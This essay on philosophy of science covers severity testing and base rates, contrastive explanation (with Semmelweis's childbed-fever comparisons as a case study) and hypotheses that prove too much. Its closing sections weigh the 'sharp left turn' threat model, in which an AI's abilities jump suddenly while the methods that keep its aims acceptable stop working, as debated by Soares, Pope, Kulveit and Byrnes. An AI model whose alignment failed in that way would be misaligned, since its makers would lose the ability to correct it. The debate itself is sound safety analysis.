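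Mayo also answers more generally that severity was never meant to be a probability of the hypothesis. Howson had said that "what everyone really wants to know" is how probable it is that a hypothesis is false, given that the test accepted it, and Mayo disputes this in her reply to him. Spanos (2010) explains that hypotheses do not have probabilities in frequentist testing. A patient either has the disease or doesn't, and the 2 per cent describes the group of people who test positive. gsganden is unconvinced, because we could just as well treat 2 per cent as a reasonable degree of belief about the patient.

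*Comedy Hour at the Bayesian (Epistemology) Retreat* (Mayo 2012) describes a similar case that Mayo and the philosopher Peter Achinstein have debated. A student called Isaac gets very high scores on a series of tests. Such scores are practically certain if he is ready for college and have a probability of 0.05 if he is not. Suppose he comes from a town where only one student in a thousand is ready. The probability that he is ready, given his scores, is then about 2 per cent, but the scores are just as severe a test of his readiness as they would be anywhere else. It seems unfair to judge Isaac by his neighbours, but if a college admitted everyone from the town with such scores, most of them would not be ready.

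Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, agrees with Mayo that Howson misunderstood classical statistics. He thinks Achinstein's version depends on largely undefended assumptions about what matters to us when we evaluate a hypothesis. But he finds Mayo's positive arguments no more decisive, and doubts that they would persuade anyone not already sympathetic to classical statistics.

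Peirce's position was less absolute than the frequentist reply. In a passage quoted by Mayo, he allowed that reasoning from prior probabilities would be sound if they were "solid statistical facts, like those upon which the insurance business rests". The rate of a disease is such a fact, and a doctor who ignored it in Howson's example would treat about fifty healthy people for every sick one. The hypothesis that matter is made of atoms has no such rate. Howson's example therefore shows that a doctor cannot decide what to believe about a patient from severity alone, but it is a weaker objection to relying on severity where there is no base rate.

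## Named alternatives in explanation: why this rather than that

A doctor uses a test result to choose between hypotheses about whether a patient is ill. If the patient already knows he is ill, he may want to know why, and the right answer depends on what he is comparing himself with, which he may not have said.

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated this with a story about Willie Sutton, who robbed American banks in the 1920s and 1930s. A priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that that was where the money was. The priest meant to ask why he robbed banks rather than earning an honest living. Sutton answered as if the foil were robbing somewhere else, such as a corner shop. (The story is apocryphal, according to the blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*.)

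Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Doing Things for Reasons* suggests two ways to understand Sutton's joke that he robbed banks because that's where the money was. Sutton may be dodging the question, like someone who says that Clinton won the election because he got more votes. Or his explanation may be so obviously good that the joke is on whoever asked. Both readings make sense once we separate the alternatives to robbing banks. The money explains why Sutton robbed banks rather than shops, but not why he chose crime, because the money would have been in the banks even if he had become a plumber.

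### Topic, contrast class and relevance

In *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which he analyses into three parts. The topic is the statement to be explained, such as "Sutton robs banks". The contrast class consists of the topic and its foils. The relevance relation determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. The priest and Sutton had the same topic in mind but different contrast classes.

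Two questions can also share a topic and a contrast class but differ in the relevance relation. In one of van Fraassen's examples, a father asks his son why the porch light is on, and the son says that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. In either of two situations, the father is asking why the light is on rather than off. The son's answer sounds impudent if the father wanted to know whether they were expecting guests, but it is what he needs to know if they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit.

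An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the topic, X the contrast class and A the reason. Anyone who gives such an answer claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, and that A is true and relevant. The question therefore presupposes that P is the only true member of X. If Peter and Paul both have a disease, we cannot explain why Peter rather than Paul has it, and can only correct the person who asked.

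Van Fraassen also uses the relevance relation to explain why some explanations seem to run in only one direction. If a flagpole is 100 feet high and its shadow is 75 feet long, we can calculate either length from the other and the angle of the sun. The pole's height explains the shadow's length, but the shadow does not normally explain the height. He describes a tower whose owner vowed that its shadow would cover a certain terrace at every sunset, and built it high enough for that. He thinks the shadow can help to explain this tower's height. But the owner's wish for a long shadow caused the tower to be so high, not the shadow itself, so the story may not show that the direction of explanation can be reversed.

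### Finding what made the difference

Lipton's *Making a Difference* proposes that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we should cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. For example, a drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, when there was no drought. It does not explain why India, rather than another country with the same drought, had a famine. A lack of food reserves might explain that.

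The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a different condition, that the cause we cite must be one that would not have been a cause of the foil if the foil had happened. His example was his visit to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains his choice because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford, but his wish to see friends does not, because he had friends in both places. Lipton objects that if both universities had invited him, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition but would no longer explain the choice. The difference condition correctly rules out this explanation, because Oxford's invitation would be the counterpart of Monash's.

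It is not always clear what a counterpart is. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that has nothing to do with why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) discusses which absences matter. Lipton also acknowledges that some questions do not involve a second case. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but we are not comparing that thermometer with another one.

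### The patient with paresis

Paresis is a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, most of whom never get it. It became a standard example because the philosopher Carl Hempel had held that an explanation must give good grounds for expecting the event it explains. Untreated syphilis doesn't give good grounds for expecting paresis, yet a doctor would surely mention the syphilis if a patient asked why he had paresis.

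In van Fraassen's version, a mother asks why her eldest son, the mayor, has paresis. If she is comparing him with his brothers, who never had syphilis, his untreated syphilis is a good answer. But suppose someone asks the same question after hearing that every member of the mayor's country club has a history of untreated syphilis. If they want to know why he, rather than another member, got paresis, his syphilis is no answer.

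A good answer has to favour the topic over the foils. Bengt Hansson suggested that it does so when the topic's probability, given the answer, is higher than the average probability of all the members of the contrast class. Suppose untreated syphilis leads to paresis 10 per cent of the time, and the mayor has two healthy brothers. His probability of paresis is 0.1 and the average for the three sons is 0.033, so his syphilis favours him over his brothers. At the club, everyone's probability is 0.1 and so is the average, so his syphilis does not favour him over the other members.

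Van Fraassen rejects Hansson's measure because it also accepts bad explanations. Nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, so by this measure "he took vitamin C" is a good explanation of the recovery even if the vitamin has no effect. Lipton's condition requires a cause, so it excludes the vitamin. But to apply it, we must already know, or be able to find out, whether the vitamin causes recovery.

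The difference condition gives the same results as van Fraassen's analysis for paresis. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not, the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, even though Smith was still unlikely to develop it. If both had untreated syphilis, it does not explain the contrast. To explain why Smith got paresis when most people with untreated syphilis do not, we need some other difference between him and them, which may not exist if the outcome was a matter of chance.

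Van Fraassen and Lipton disagree about how much an explanation depends on the person asking. Van Fraassen holds that "because" indicates only that the reason given is of the kind the context calls for, and he denies that being explanatory is an extra sign that a theory is true. Lipton lets the questioner choose the foil, but he holds that whether syphilis made the difference is then a matter of fact.

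### Whether every explanation needs a foil

Some philosophers think contrastive questions reduce to ordinary ones. On this view, we explain why Johnson rather than Christie won a race by explaining why Johnson won and adding that there could be only one winner. Lipton, who attributes a view of this kind to Dennis Temple, points out that it fails when the fact and the foil are compatible. Smith's paresis did not protect Jones, so explaining why Smith got it does not explain why Jones didn't. The view also fails for races. If the race was at high altitude, and Johnson and Williams were equally good at altitude but Christie was not, that would explain why Johnson beat Christie but not why he beat Williams, even though Johnson's victory ruled out a win by either.

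Conversely, a full explanation of an event can leave the contrastive question unanswered. Suppose a car is belching black smoke, and its owner receives a complete list of causes from which the smoke follows. Lipton notes that many of these causes also make the car run, so removing one of them might only stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

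But Lipton's own account partly reduces contrastive questions to ordinary ones. He thinks that when we ask why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, we usually want to know only what would have been different in Smith's past if he had not fallen ill. This question alone is too vague to answer, because Smith might have stayed healthy in many ways. Comparing him with Jones makes it more definite, because we then hold fixed everything in Smith's past that he shares with Jones, even the similarities we do not know about. So Lipton does not treat the contrast as a separate kind of fact, but the ordinary question still needs a foil to have a definite answer.

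A more modest objection is that only some why-questions are contrastive. Lewis distinguished these from plain why-questions. A car crash has many causes, such as an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, and someone who simply asks why it happened may want to know about any of them. Salmon also denied that every explanation needs a foil. He held that we can explain an event even if it was very improbable. For example, a small sample of uranium is unlikely to emit radiation in any given short interval, but when it does, its atomic structure explains the emission, although nothing explains why one atom decayed rather than an identical one beside it.

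Van Fraassen replies that we explain this event only as the decay of a uranium atom, not as a decay at this particular time. Khalifa, a self-described "card-carrying explanatory contrastivist", says that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is quite different from explaining why Jane did well in chemistry rather than biology. His example shows that the same sentence can be used to ask several questions, but not that everyone who asks one has a particular foil in mind, unless "it did not happen" counts as a foil. If it does, the claim that every explanation needs a foil is much easier to defend but tells us little.

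Christopher Hitchcock argued in 1999 that anyone who thinks we can explain a chance event should also accept that we can explain why it happened rather than something else. Many philosophers had accepted the first kind of explanation but denied the second. Hitchcock's approach is to assume that one of the two outcomes occurred, and then ask whether the proposed reason affects which one it was.

Suppose urn A holds 10 green, 10 red and 80 white balls, and urn B holds 10 green, 40 red and 50 white. Someone draws a green ball from urn A. The probability of drawing green was 0.1 for either urn, so the choice of urn does not help to explain why the ball is green. But given that the ball is green or red, the probability of green is 0.5 for urn A and 0.2 for urn B. The choice of urn A therefore helps to explain why the ball is green rather than red, even though the draw was random.

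The urn example is also evidence against reducing contrastive questions to plain ones, because in it a fact that is irrelevant to the plain question is relevant to the contrastive one. But Hitchcock's approach does not help with the two uranium atoms. Given that one of them decayed first, their identical structure gives no reason to expect that it was this one rather than the other.

Jonathan Schaffer has extended the idea from explanation to knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* explains that, on such contrastive views, knowledge is a relation between a person, a proposition and a contrast. Someone looking at a wet street might know that it rained rather than that nothing wet the street, but not that it rained rather than that the cart came.

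### Two maternity clinics

Lipton compares contrastive explanation to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which we look for an unknown cause by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar one where it does not. In the 1840s, the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis used such comparisons at the General Hospital in Vienna to investigate childbed fever, an often fatal infection after childbirth.

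From 1840, medical students and junior doctors trained in the hospital's first maternity clinic and midwives in its second. *Dr. Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis* puts the death rate in the first clinic at three times that in the second. Many doctors blamed childbed fever on influences in the atmosphere or the earth, but both clinics were in the same hospital and had the same air. If such influences had determined the death rates, the rates should have been about equal.

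A condition shared by both clinics could not by itself explain the difference between them, but the comparison did not rule out that it played a part. Women also died in the second clinic, and the shared condition might have killed them. It might even have been necessary for the deaths in the first clinic, as oxygen is for a fire that a spark sets off.

Semmelweis probably went too far in dismissing overcrowding. He found that deaths in the first clinic did not fall in months when fewer women came. But the hospital sometimes moved large numbers of sick women out of that clinic, and their deaths did not appear in its figures. In *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) looked at later figures from both clinics that did not have this problem and found a higher death rate in crowded months.

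The clinics also differed in several ways, any of which might have been responsible. An official committee had suggested badly washed bed linen and the unfavourable position of the wards in the new building. But according to a report of 1852, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, the death rates had been about equal before the authorities assigned the male students to one clinic and the midwives to the other. The position of the wards had not changed, so it was a poor explanation of a difference that appeared later.

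Semmelweis noticed that women in the second clinic gave birth lying on their sides, and he introduced this position in the first, but it did not solve the problem. The method can test only differences that somebody has noticed, so it too may end with the best of a bad lot.

The patients were not quite the same either. The day and hour when a woman arrived decided which clinic admitted her, which should have made the two groups similar. But women knew the first clinic's reputation and tried to come when it was closed to admissions. Stang and colleagues suspect that healthy women were better able to do this. Nobody recorded the women's health on arrival, so comparing the clinics cannot fully separate the effects of worse treatment from those of worse health.

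Comparisons within the first clinic held the building and the air fixed. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (2025) recounts that women who gave birth in the street before reaching the hospital fell ill less often. The students had little reason to examine them, because the birth was over. Women with long labours, whom students in the first clinic examined many times, were in great danger there but not in the second clinic. These observations pointed towards the examinations, although Semmelweis did not count deaths after street births separately, so we have no rate for them.

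In March 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. The autopsy on Kolletschka's own body revealed much the same damage as in women who had died of childbed fever. Students and doctors in the first clinic carried out autopsies and then examined patients, whereas the midwives' pupils did not attend autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that hands were carrying "cadaverous particles" from the dead to the living. In the middle of May he introduced handwashing with chlorine. Stang and colleagues recalculated the deaths in the first clinic:

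| Period | What happened in the first clinic | Deaths / women admitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | no chlorine washing | 2,117 / 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | few autopsies, no chlorine washing | 75 / 1,523 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | Semmelweis back in his post, no chlorine washing | 57 / 312 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 | washing begins mid-month | 36 / 294 | 12.2% |
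| June 1847 to February 1849 | chlorine washing | 122 / 6,189 | 2.0% |

The death rate fell to 4.9 per cent before anyone was washing with chlorine, which a comparison of only the top and bottom rows would miss. Semmelweis attributed the fall to a change of staff. Another doctor, Breit, had replaced him that winter, and Breit and his students rarely took part in autopsies. Semmelweis, who performed them regularly, returned on 20 March, and in April the death rate rose to 18.3 per cent.

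This explanation fits well, but he found it after seeing the figures. The two doctors may also have differed in other ways, and the death rates alone cannot rule that out. The drop in deaths does count against the season as the main cause, since it came in winter, when deaths in the first clinic usually peaked.

That usual winter peak did not favour either hypothesis, because both predicted it, just as rain and the cart both predicted a wet street. Deaths were about twice as frequent at the peak as at the lowest point of the year, as one might expect if the weather caused the disease. But there were also more students in winter, and they practised surgery on corpses before the afternoon ward round, whereas in summer they did so in the evening, after the round, because of the heat.

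Washing with chlorine distinguished between hypotheses that the comparison of the two clinics could not. If students had been killing women by examining them too roughly, clean hands should have made no difference. In 1848, the one full calendar year of washing, 45 of 3,556 women died in the first clinic and 43 of 3,219 in the second, or 1.3 per cent in each. Moving sick women elsewhere could hardly have produced this result. Stang and colleagues calculate that the first clinic would have needed another 360 deaths, eight times the number recorded, to match its 1846 death rate. And according to Semmelweis, the mass transfers had stopped in June 1847, so deaths were missing from the earlier figures rather than those for 1848.

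Chlorine would also remove contamination that did not come from corpses, so the washing could not show that corpses were the only source of the harmful matter. In the autumn of 1847 the death rate rose again, to between 4.0 and 4.6 per cent. Semmelweis blamed careless washing in September, and then two living patients, one with a discharging cancer of the womb and the other with an infected knee. He had to widen his hypothesis to cover decaying matter from any source, not only corpses. None of his comparisons could distinguish decaying matter from a living germ carried in it. About thirty years later, Louis Pasteur grew streptococcus bacteria from the blood of a woman with childbed fever.

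## When an explanation proves too much

Semmelweis had to widen his hypothesis when it turned out that infection could come from living patients as well as corpses. The wider version still ruled out many possible results, because it implied that doctors with clean hands would lose fewer patients. But people can keep widening a hypothesis until no result would count against it, and then critics object that it proves too much. Strictly, an argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also lead to a conclusion known to be false. In practice, critics use the phrase for three different faults, and a reply that answers one may not answer the others.

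### An island, a drowning child and an empire

In the eleventh century, the monk Anselm defined God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived, and argued that such a being must exist. If it existed only in our minds, we could conceive of something greater, namely the same being existing in reality, which would contradict the definition. Another monk, Gaunilo, replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of an island more excellent than any other land. We understand the description of such an island, and an island that really existed would be more excellent than one that existed only in our minds.

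The island example doesn't identify Anselm's mistake, but it gives a reason to distrust his argument before anyone has found one.

Peirce gave the same kind of answer to the mythologists who turned heroes into sun gods. He referred to a booklet, probably one published in 1827 by Jean-Baptiste Pérès, a French librarian who argued in it that Napoleon had never existed. Pérès noted that Napoleon's name resembles Apollo's, and that Napoleon's mother was Letizia and Apollo's was Leto. He interpreted Napoleon's four brothers as the seasons and his twelve active marshals as the signs of the zodiac. Like the sun, Napoleon rose in the east, in Egypt, and went down in the western ocean, on St Helena.

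Anyone who can find resemblances to the sun in Napoleon's life could also find them in the life of a legendary hero who really lived. Such resemblances are therefore about as probable if the hero was a real man as if he was a myth, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. An argument of this kind cannot distinguish between the two hypotheses, because it reaches the same conclusion whether that conclusion is true or false.

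One counterexample does more damage to Anselm than to the mythologists. Anselm claimed that his conclusion followed with certainty, so one false conclusion from equally good premises would refute him. The mythologists could say that their method is usually right and that Napoleon is a rare exception. This would be a good answer if only one real career in a hundred had as many solar features as Napoleon's. Peirce ruled it out by claiming more generally that any two things resemble each other if far-fetched resemblances count.

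An explanation can also fail because it fits every possible outcome. The philosopher Karl Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of the psychologist Alfred Adler could say that both men felt inferior, so the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Because this explanation fits both acts, it doesn't explain why a man tried to drown the child rather than save it.

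An explanation that fits every possible outcome cannot make each of them highly probable, because the probabilities of outcomes that exclude one another cannot add up to more than 1. If a man on the bank might do any of five things, and his feelings of inferiority fit them all equally well, each has a probability of 0.2 under that explanation. If a rival explanation gave a probability of 0.8 to what he actually did, the evidence would favour the rival by four to one. The first explanation seems stronger than that because the person giving it already knows the outcome and chooses the version that fits.

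A hypothesis that spreads probability evenly can still be true. For example, the hypothesis that a lottery was fair gives every ticket the same tiny chance of winning. It may well be true, but it doesn't explain why Ann won rather than Bob.

An explanation can also cite a cause that was present where the effect was absent. Edward Gibbon, in his history of the Roman empire, counted Christianity among the causes of its decline. But the western half fell in the fifth century, while the eastern half, which was at least as Christian, lasted until 1453. By Lipton's difference condition, a cause both halves shared cannot explain why one fell rather than the other. As with the air in the two Vienna clinics, Christianity may still have contributed to the fall of the West.

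### Three honest replies

A defender can deny the parallel. Anselm replied to Gaunilo that his reasoning applied only to that than which nothing greater can be conceived, and an island is not such a thing. Alvin Plantinga later argued in support that the qualities that make an island good have no maximum. Someone could always add another palm tree, whereas knowledge cannot go beyond knowing everything. This reply works only if the argument depends on that difference, since any two things differ in some way.

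Another reply is to accept the consequence. The bright spot at the centre of a ball's shadow, which Salmon showed his class, was first used to argue that the wave theory of light proved too much. In 1818 the mathematician Siméon Poisson deduced from the theory that a round object's shadow would have such a spot, and he thought this absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. A defender who accepts a consequence without such evidence only adds a second doubtful claim to the first.

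Finally, the defender can add a missing condition. A historian might say that Christianity weakened an empire only if it also had a long frontier to defend, as the western half did along the Rhine and the upper Danube. We can measure a frontier without knowing which half of the empire fell, and we can look for the same pattern in other states. But if the historian says instead that the West was "ripe for collapse", and the only sign of ripeness is the collapse itself, the hypothesis fits every outcome. Even a good condition makes the hypothesis less probable at the outset, because the historian is now making two claims and either could be wrong.

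### Adaptive stories in biology

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin raised this kind of objection in 1979, when they complained that many biologists treated every trait of an animal as an adaptation, something natural selection had favoured for its usefulness. They said that when one story about a trait's use failed, these biologists told another, and that they often accepted a story merely because it was plausible.

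One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards. At first, the returning males attacked both the dummy and their own mates, but they attacked much less after the eggs were laid. Barash reasoned that selection had favoured males who guarded against rivals while a rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have got used to the dummy. Barash could have checked by showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid.

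Both explanations predicted the decline that Barash saw, so his experiment could not decide between them. His explanation may be false, but it does not fit every possible outcome. It predicted that a male who first saw the dummy after the eggs were laid would be fairly calm. It also gave some reason to expect similar behaviour in related species, but Gould and Lewontin reported that another team had looked for it in eastern bluebirds and found none.

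The objection fails against some adaptive explanations. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton considered insects whose offspring mate where they hatch, before the females fly off. If one mother lays all the eggs in a place, her sons compete only with each other, and she needs just enough of them to fertilise her daughters. With more mothers, each does better by producing more sons, because they can also mate with other mothers' daughters. Hamilton calculated that when *n* mothers lay equal numbers of eggs, the best proportion of sons is (*n* − 1)/2*n*, which is a quarter for two mothers, a third for three and 45 per cent for ten. Biologists have since found that in several wasp species, lone mothers produce mostly daughters and the share of sons rises with the number of mothers.

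If these counts had come out differently, a determined adaptationist would have looked for another explanation. That is a reason to distrust the adaptationist's general confidence, but not Hamilton's formula, which rules out most possible results. In the trick-deck example, the hypothesis that the deck was some kind of trick deck was similarly vague, while the hypothesis that it held 52 aces of diamonds was definite. Critics who say that a hypothesis proves too much therefore have to show that the hypothesis itself is at fault, and not just its supporters' habit of replacing one hypothesis with another.

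### Why human abilities rose so quickly

AI researchers have had a similar argument about human history. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming, writing and industry all appeared within roughly the last 12,000 years, which is too short a time for genetic evolution to explain most of the change. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that AI may go through a similar change, which he calls a "sharp left turn". An AI's abilities would suddenly extend to many new fields, while the methods that had kept its aims acceptable to its makers would stop working.

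The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that human evolution is not evidence for such a jump in AI. In his account, animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and natural selection changes a species' genes only slightly each generation. Humans began to pass on some of their learning through culture, so each generation could start from what the previous one knew.

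Pope supports this with a rough calculation. If a brain updates what it has learned twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes only one. Even if just 1 part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation permanently, that is 120,000 updates. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The calculation assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, which would be hard to check.

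Pope argues that AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of training millions of small learners and deleting each one. Each new model also uses far more computing power than the last, so even perfect reuse of the earlier work would not produce a comparable leap. Pope accepts that AI could still advance very quickly, for example if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the human one, and he claims that human history is the wrong evidence for predicting such an advance.

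In a discussion below Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Pope restated this in terms of likelihoods. Soares thinks that general features of learning systems cause sudden jumps, and that humanity's rise would have been very unlikely without those features. Pope thinks it would have been almost certain anyway, because culture removed a bottleneck peculiar to evolution. If Pope is right, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and humanity's rise is almost no evidence for Soares's view, just as a wet street is no evidence of rain where a cart washes the street every dry night.

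His conclusion depends on "almost certain". Suppose the general features have a prior of 0.2 and would make the human rise certain:

| Probability of the human rise without general features | Posterior of general features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 |

If the human rise was likely but far from certain without the general features, it is still evidence for them.

### The same cause in other species

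Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, objected that humans are not the only animals that pass on what they learn. Young animals imitate and learn from their parents. Mothers also affect their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams for later generations to use. Ways of passing things on without genes are so useful that they have evolved many times. If they were enough to cause an explosion of abilities, many species should have had one.

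Pope's own calculation has the same problem. If chimpanzees keep only a thousandth of the share he allowed humans, or one part in ten million, their culture should still advance 120 times as fast as their genes. Yet chimpanzees have no cities, so the cause seems to be present without the effect.

Pope replied by adding a condition. He said the channels in other species are saturated, meaning that each generation passes on about as much as the one before. A young chimpanzee benefits from what its mother knows, but its own offspring start from roughly the same place. Human culture passes on more over time, so learning can build up. This would explain why humans rather than chimpanzees took off, but Kulveit observed that it doesn't explain what causes the threshold or how large it is.

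Kulveit also named other possible causes. In one, learned behaviours began to spread like an epidemic, with each carrier passing them to more than one other individual on average. In others, humans competed to outwit each other, lived in larger groups, or in effect domesticated themselves by selecting against aggression. More than one of these could be true, so they are rivals only when someone offers one as the main cause. Kulveit did not list what each predicts about other animals, but they do seem to have different implications:

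| Proposed cause of the human rise | What we should expect in other animals |
|---|---|
| Passing on learning at all | A sudden rise in every species that learns much from its elders |
| Passing on a growing amount | Plenty of learning from elders, but a stock of knowledge that soon stops growing |
| Behaviours spreading like an epidemic | Traditions that usually die out, and a large effect from a small improvement in copying |
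| Competition to outwit each other | The largest gains in intelligence where animals compete by predicting each other's behaviour |
| Living in large groups | Larger brains in species with larger groups |
| Selection against aggression | Better cooperation and social learning in tamer species than in their fiercer relatives |

Only the prediction in the top row is plainly false. It is hard to decide between the rest by comparing humans with chimpanzees today, because culture has changed humans over thousands of generations. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* describes a study by Michael Tomasello's team that tested 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did better only at social learning. Better social learning may have started the human rise, or it may have evolved because people already had so much to learn from each other.

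Another difficulty is that culture alone does not explain why the rise came when it did rather than 100,000 years earlier, since people passed on learning for most of our species' history without building cities. But steady growth can look sudden. If the stock of human knowledge had doubled every 10,000 years, half of it would date from the last 10,000 years, even though nothing special happened at the start of that period.

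### Chimpanzees, bumblebees and pigeons

Some researchers have proposed that only humans can learn from others what they could not work out alone. Two experiments published in 2024 tested this in other animals.

Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues gave a puzzle box to 66 chimpanzees living in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia (*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, 2024). To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball inside and push the drawer shut. In three months, none of them managed it. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Fourteen more chimpanzees learned the skill, each after seeing at least nine successful attempts.

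According to the rival "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, apes reinvent behaviours individually instead of copying know-how from each other, although others may draw an ape's attention to the right place or object. If so, the chimpanzees should have kept failing, so their success favours copying. They might conceivably have succeeded just because they had more time, but who learned, and in what order, matched who had watched whom. The evidence for the three months of failure is incomplete because thieves took recordings of hundreds of attempts, leaving 71 videos from one group and the researchers' own observations.

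*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in an animal with a much smaller brain. The bees had to push aside a blue tab, for no reward, before they could push a red tab and reach sugar solution. Three colonies without a demonstrator never opened the box, although two had 36 hours with it and the third had 72. Of 15 bees that foraged alongside a trained demonstrator for at most about 13 hours, five learned to open it. Only two of the five went on to open ten or more boxes by themselves.

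These experiments make it hard to claim that humans advanced so far simply because they could learn what they could not invent. But in both cases, people solved the puzzle and trained the first animal. The experiments tested whether animals can copy, and provide little evidence about whether animals improve on what they have copied, generation after generation.

There is some evidence that they do. Bridges and colleagues recount how a young Japanese macaque called Imo began washing sweet potatoes in a stream in 1953. Within ten years, the macaques were dipping them in seawater between bites, perhaps for the taste. In an experiment, pairs of homing pigeons found better routes when researchers kept replacing one member with a newcomer than when the pairs stayed the same.

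The pigeons' routes might have improved for a simpler reason than the birds building on each other's ideas. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reports that simulated navigators can also improve their routes over generations, without sophisticated communication or thought. The paper sets out four core requirements for cumulative culture: interaction between individuals must introduce variation, others must learn the new behaviour socially, performance must improve, and the process must repeat over generations. Few of the claimed animal examples meet all four, though the pigeons have been counted among those that do.

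*Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) compares human culture with animal cultures and other forms of inheritance. It concludes that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain human success. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) mentions humpback whale songs, which grow more complex as they spread between groups. Morgan and Feldman think human culture is unique because it can keep accumulating without limit. Morgan told SciTechDaily that animal cultures run into constraints "that halt their evolution".

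This is close to Pope's reply that the channels in other species are saturated, and it comes from researchers comparing many kinds of inheritance. But "open-ended" mainly describes what has to be explained. If we can tell that a culture is open-ended only because it has kept growing, then open-endedness is like the West's ripeness for collapse. A condition that we could test before seeing the result would be better. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes experiments in which chains of people passed on and modified paper aeroplanes, baskets and other objects. The objects were more likely to improve when people could use teaching or language, and when they belonged to larger or partially connected groups. Researchers can vary those conditions in a laboratory, but the experiments cannot show that the same conditions caused the rise in human prehistory.

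### Whether the human case is evidence about AI

Pope also replied that he was not trying to explain why humans in particular took off. He needed the large store of wasted learning to be necessary, and accepted that it was not sufficient. A species might also need the right environment, or close attention to other members of its group. This largely answers Kulveit, because a necessary condition can be present without its effect.

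But the reply weakens Pope's claim that the human rise was almost certain without general features. If the rise needed several other conditions, it may have been improbable, and the lower rows of the table matter again. The right probability also depends on what we take the evidence to be. Suppose 100 species pass on learning and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of a sudden rise. The chance that humans will rise is 0.01, but the chance that at least one species will is 0.63. For the question of whether sudden rises require general features, the second number is probably more relevant, since any species that rose could have asked it.

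It is also hard to show that wasted learning was necessary when there has been only one such rise to study. Kulveit argued that nobody understands the human case well enough to rule out a lesson for AI. He also doubted that AI systems waste so little. In 2023, GPT-4 did not carry what a user taught it into a new conversation, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. But he did not claim that human evolution was strong evidence for a sudden jump.

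Mowshowitz argued that we would surely worry less about AI if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. The history we actually had must therefore be a reason to worry more. This reasoning is sound because the prior probability of a hypothesis is an average of its probabilities after each possible observation. If one observation would lower the probability, another must raise it.

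But the rise may be tiny. Suppose a sudden AI jump has a prior of 0.2, and a gradual human history would have lowered that to 0.02. If a gradual history had a probability of 0.5, the history we had raises the probability of a jump to 0.38. If a gradual history had a probability of only 0.01, the probability of a jump rises to 0.202. Pope replied that a gradual history was almost impossible, and that observing one would have broken nearly all his models of how learning systems gain abilities. Mowshowitz agreed that there was no point in citing a sufficiently inevitable outcome as evidence, but said that the mechanisms behind it are not obvious to most people until they have seen the result. Pope made his estimate knowing what had happened, which Peirce's first rule was meant to avoid.

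Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the dispute in 2025. He agreed with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to offer detailed lessons, but thought Pope had described only part of what makes knowledge accumulate. People must produce and transmit ideas, but they must also select the good ones and keep building on them. In his example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can judge which ideas make sense even without a computer to check their proofs.

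Pope argues that AI has already had its equivalent of the human change, because developers no longer use most of their computing power on learners they then delete. Byrnes thought that the publicly available models of the time had transmission but largely lacked selection and open-ended accumulation. A change as large as the human one might therefore still come, though he expected it to take longer than a single training run.

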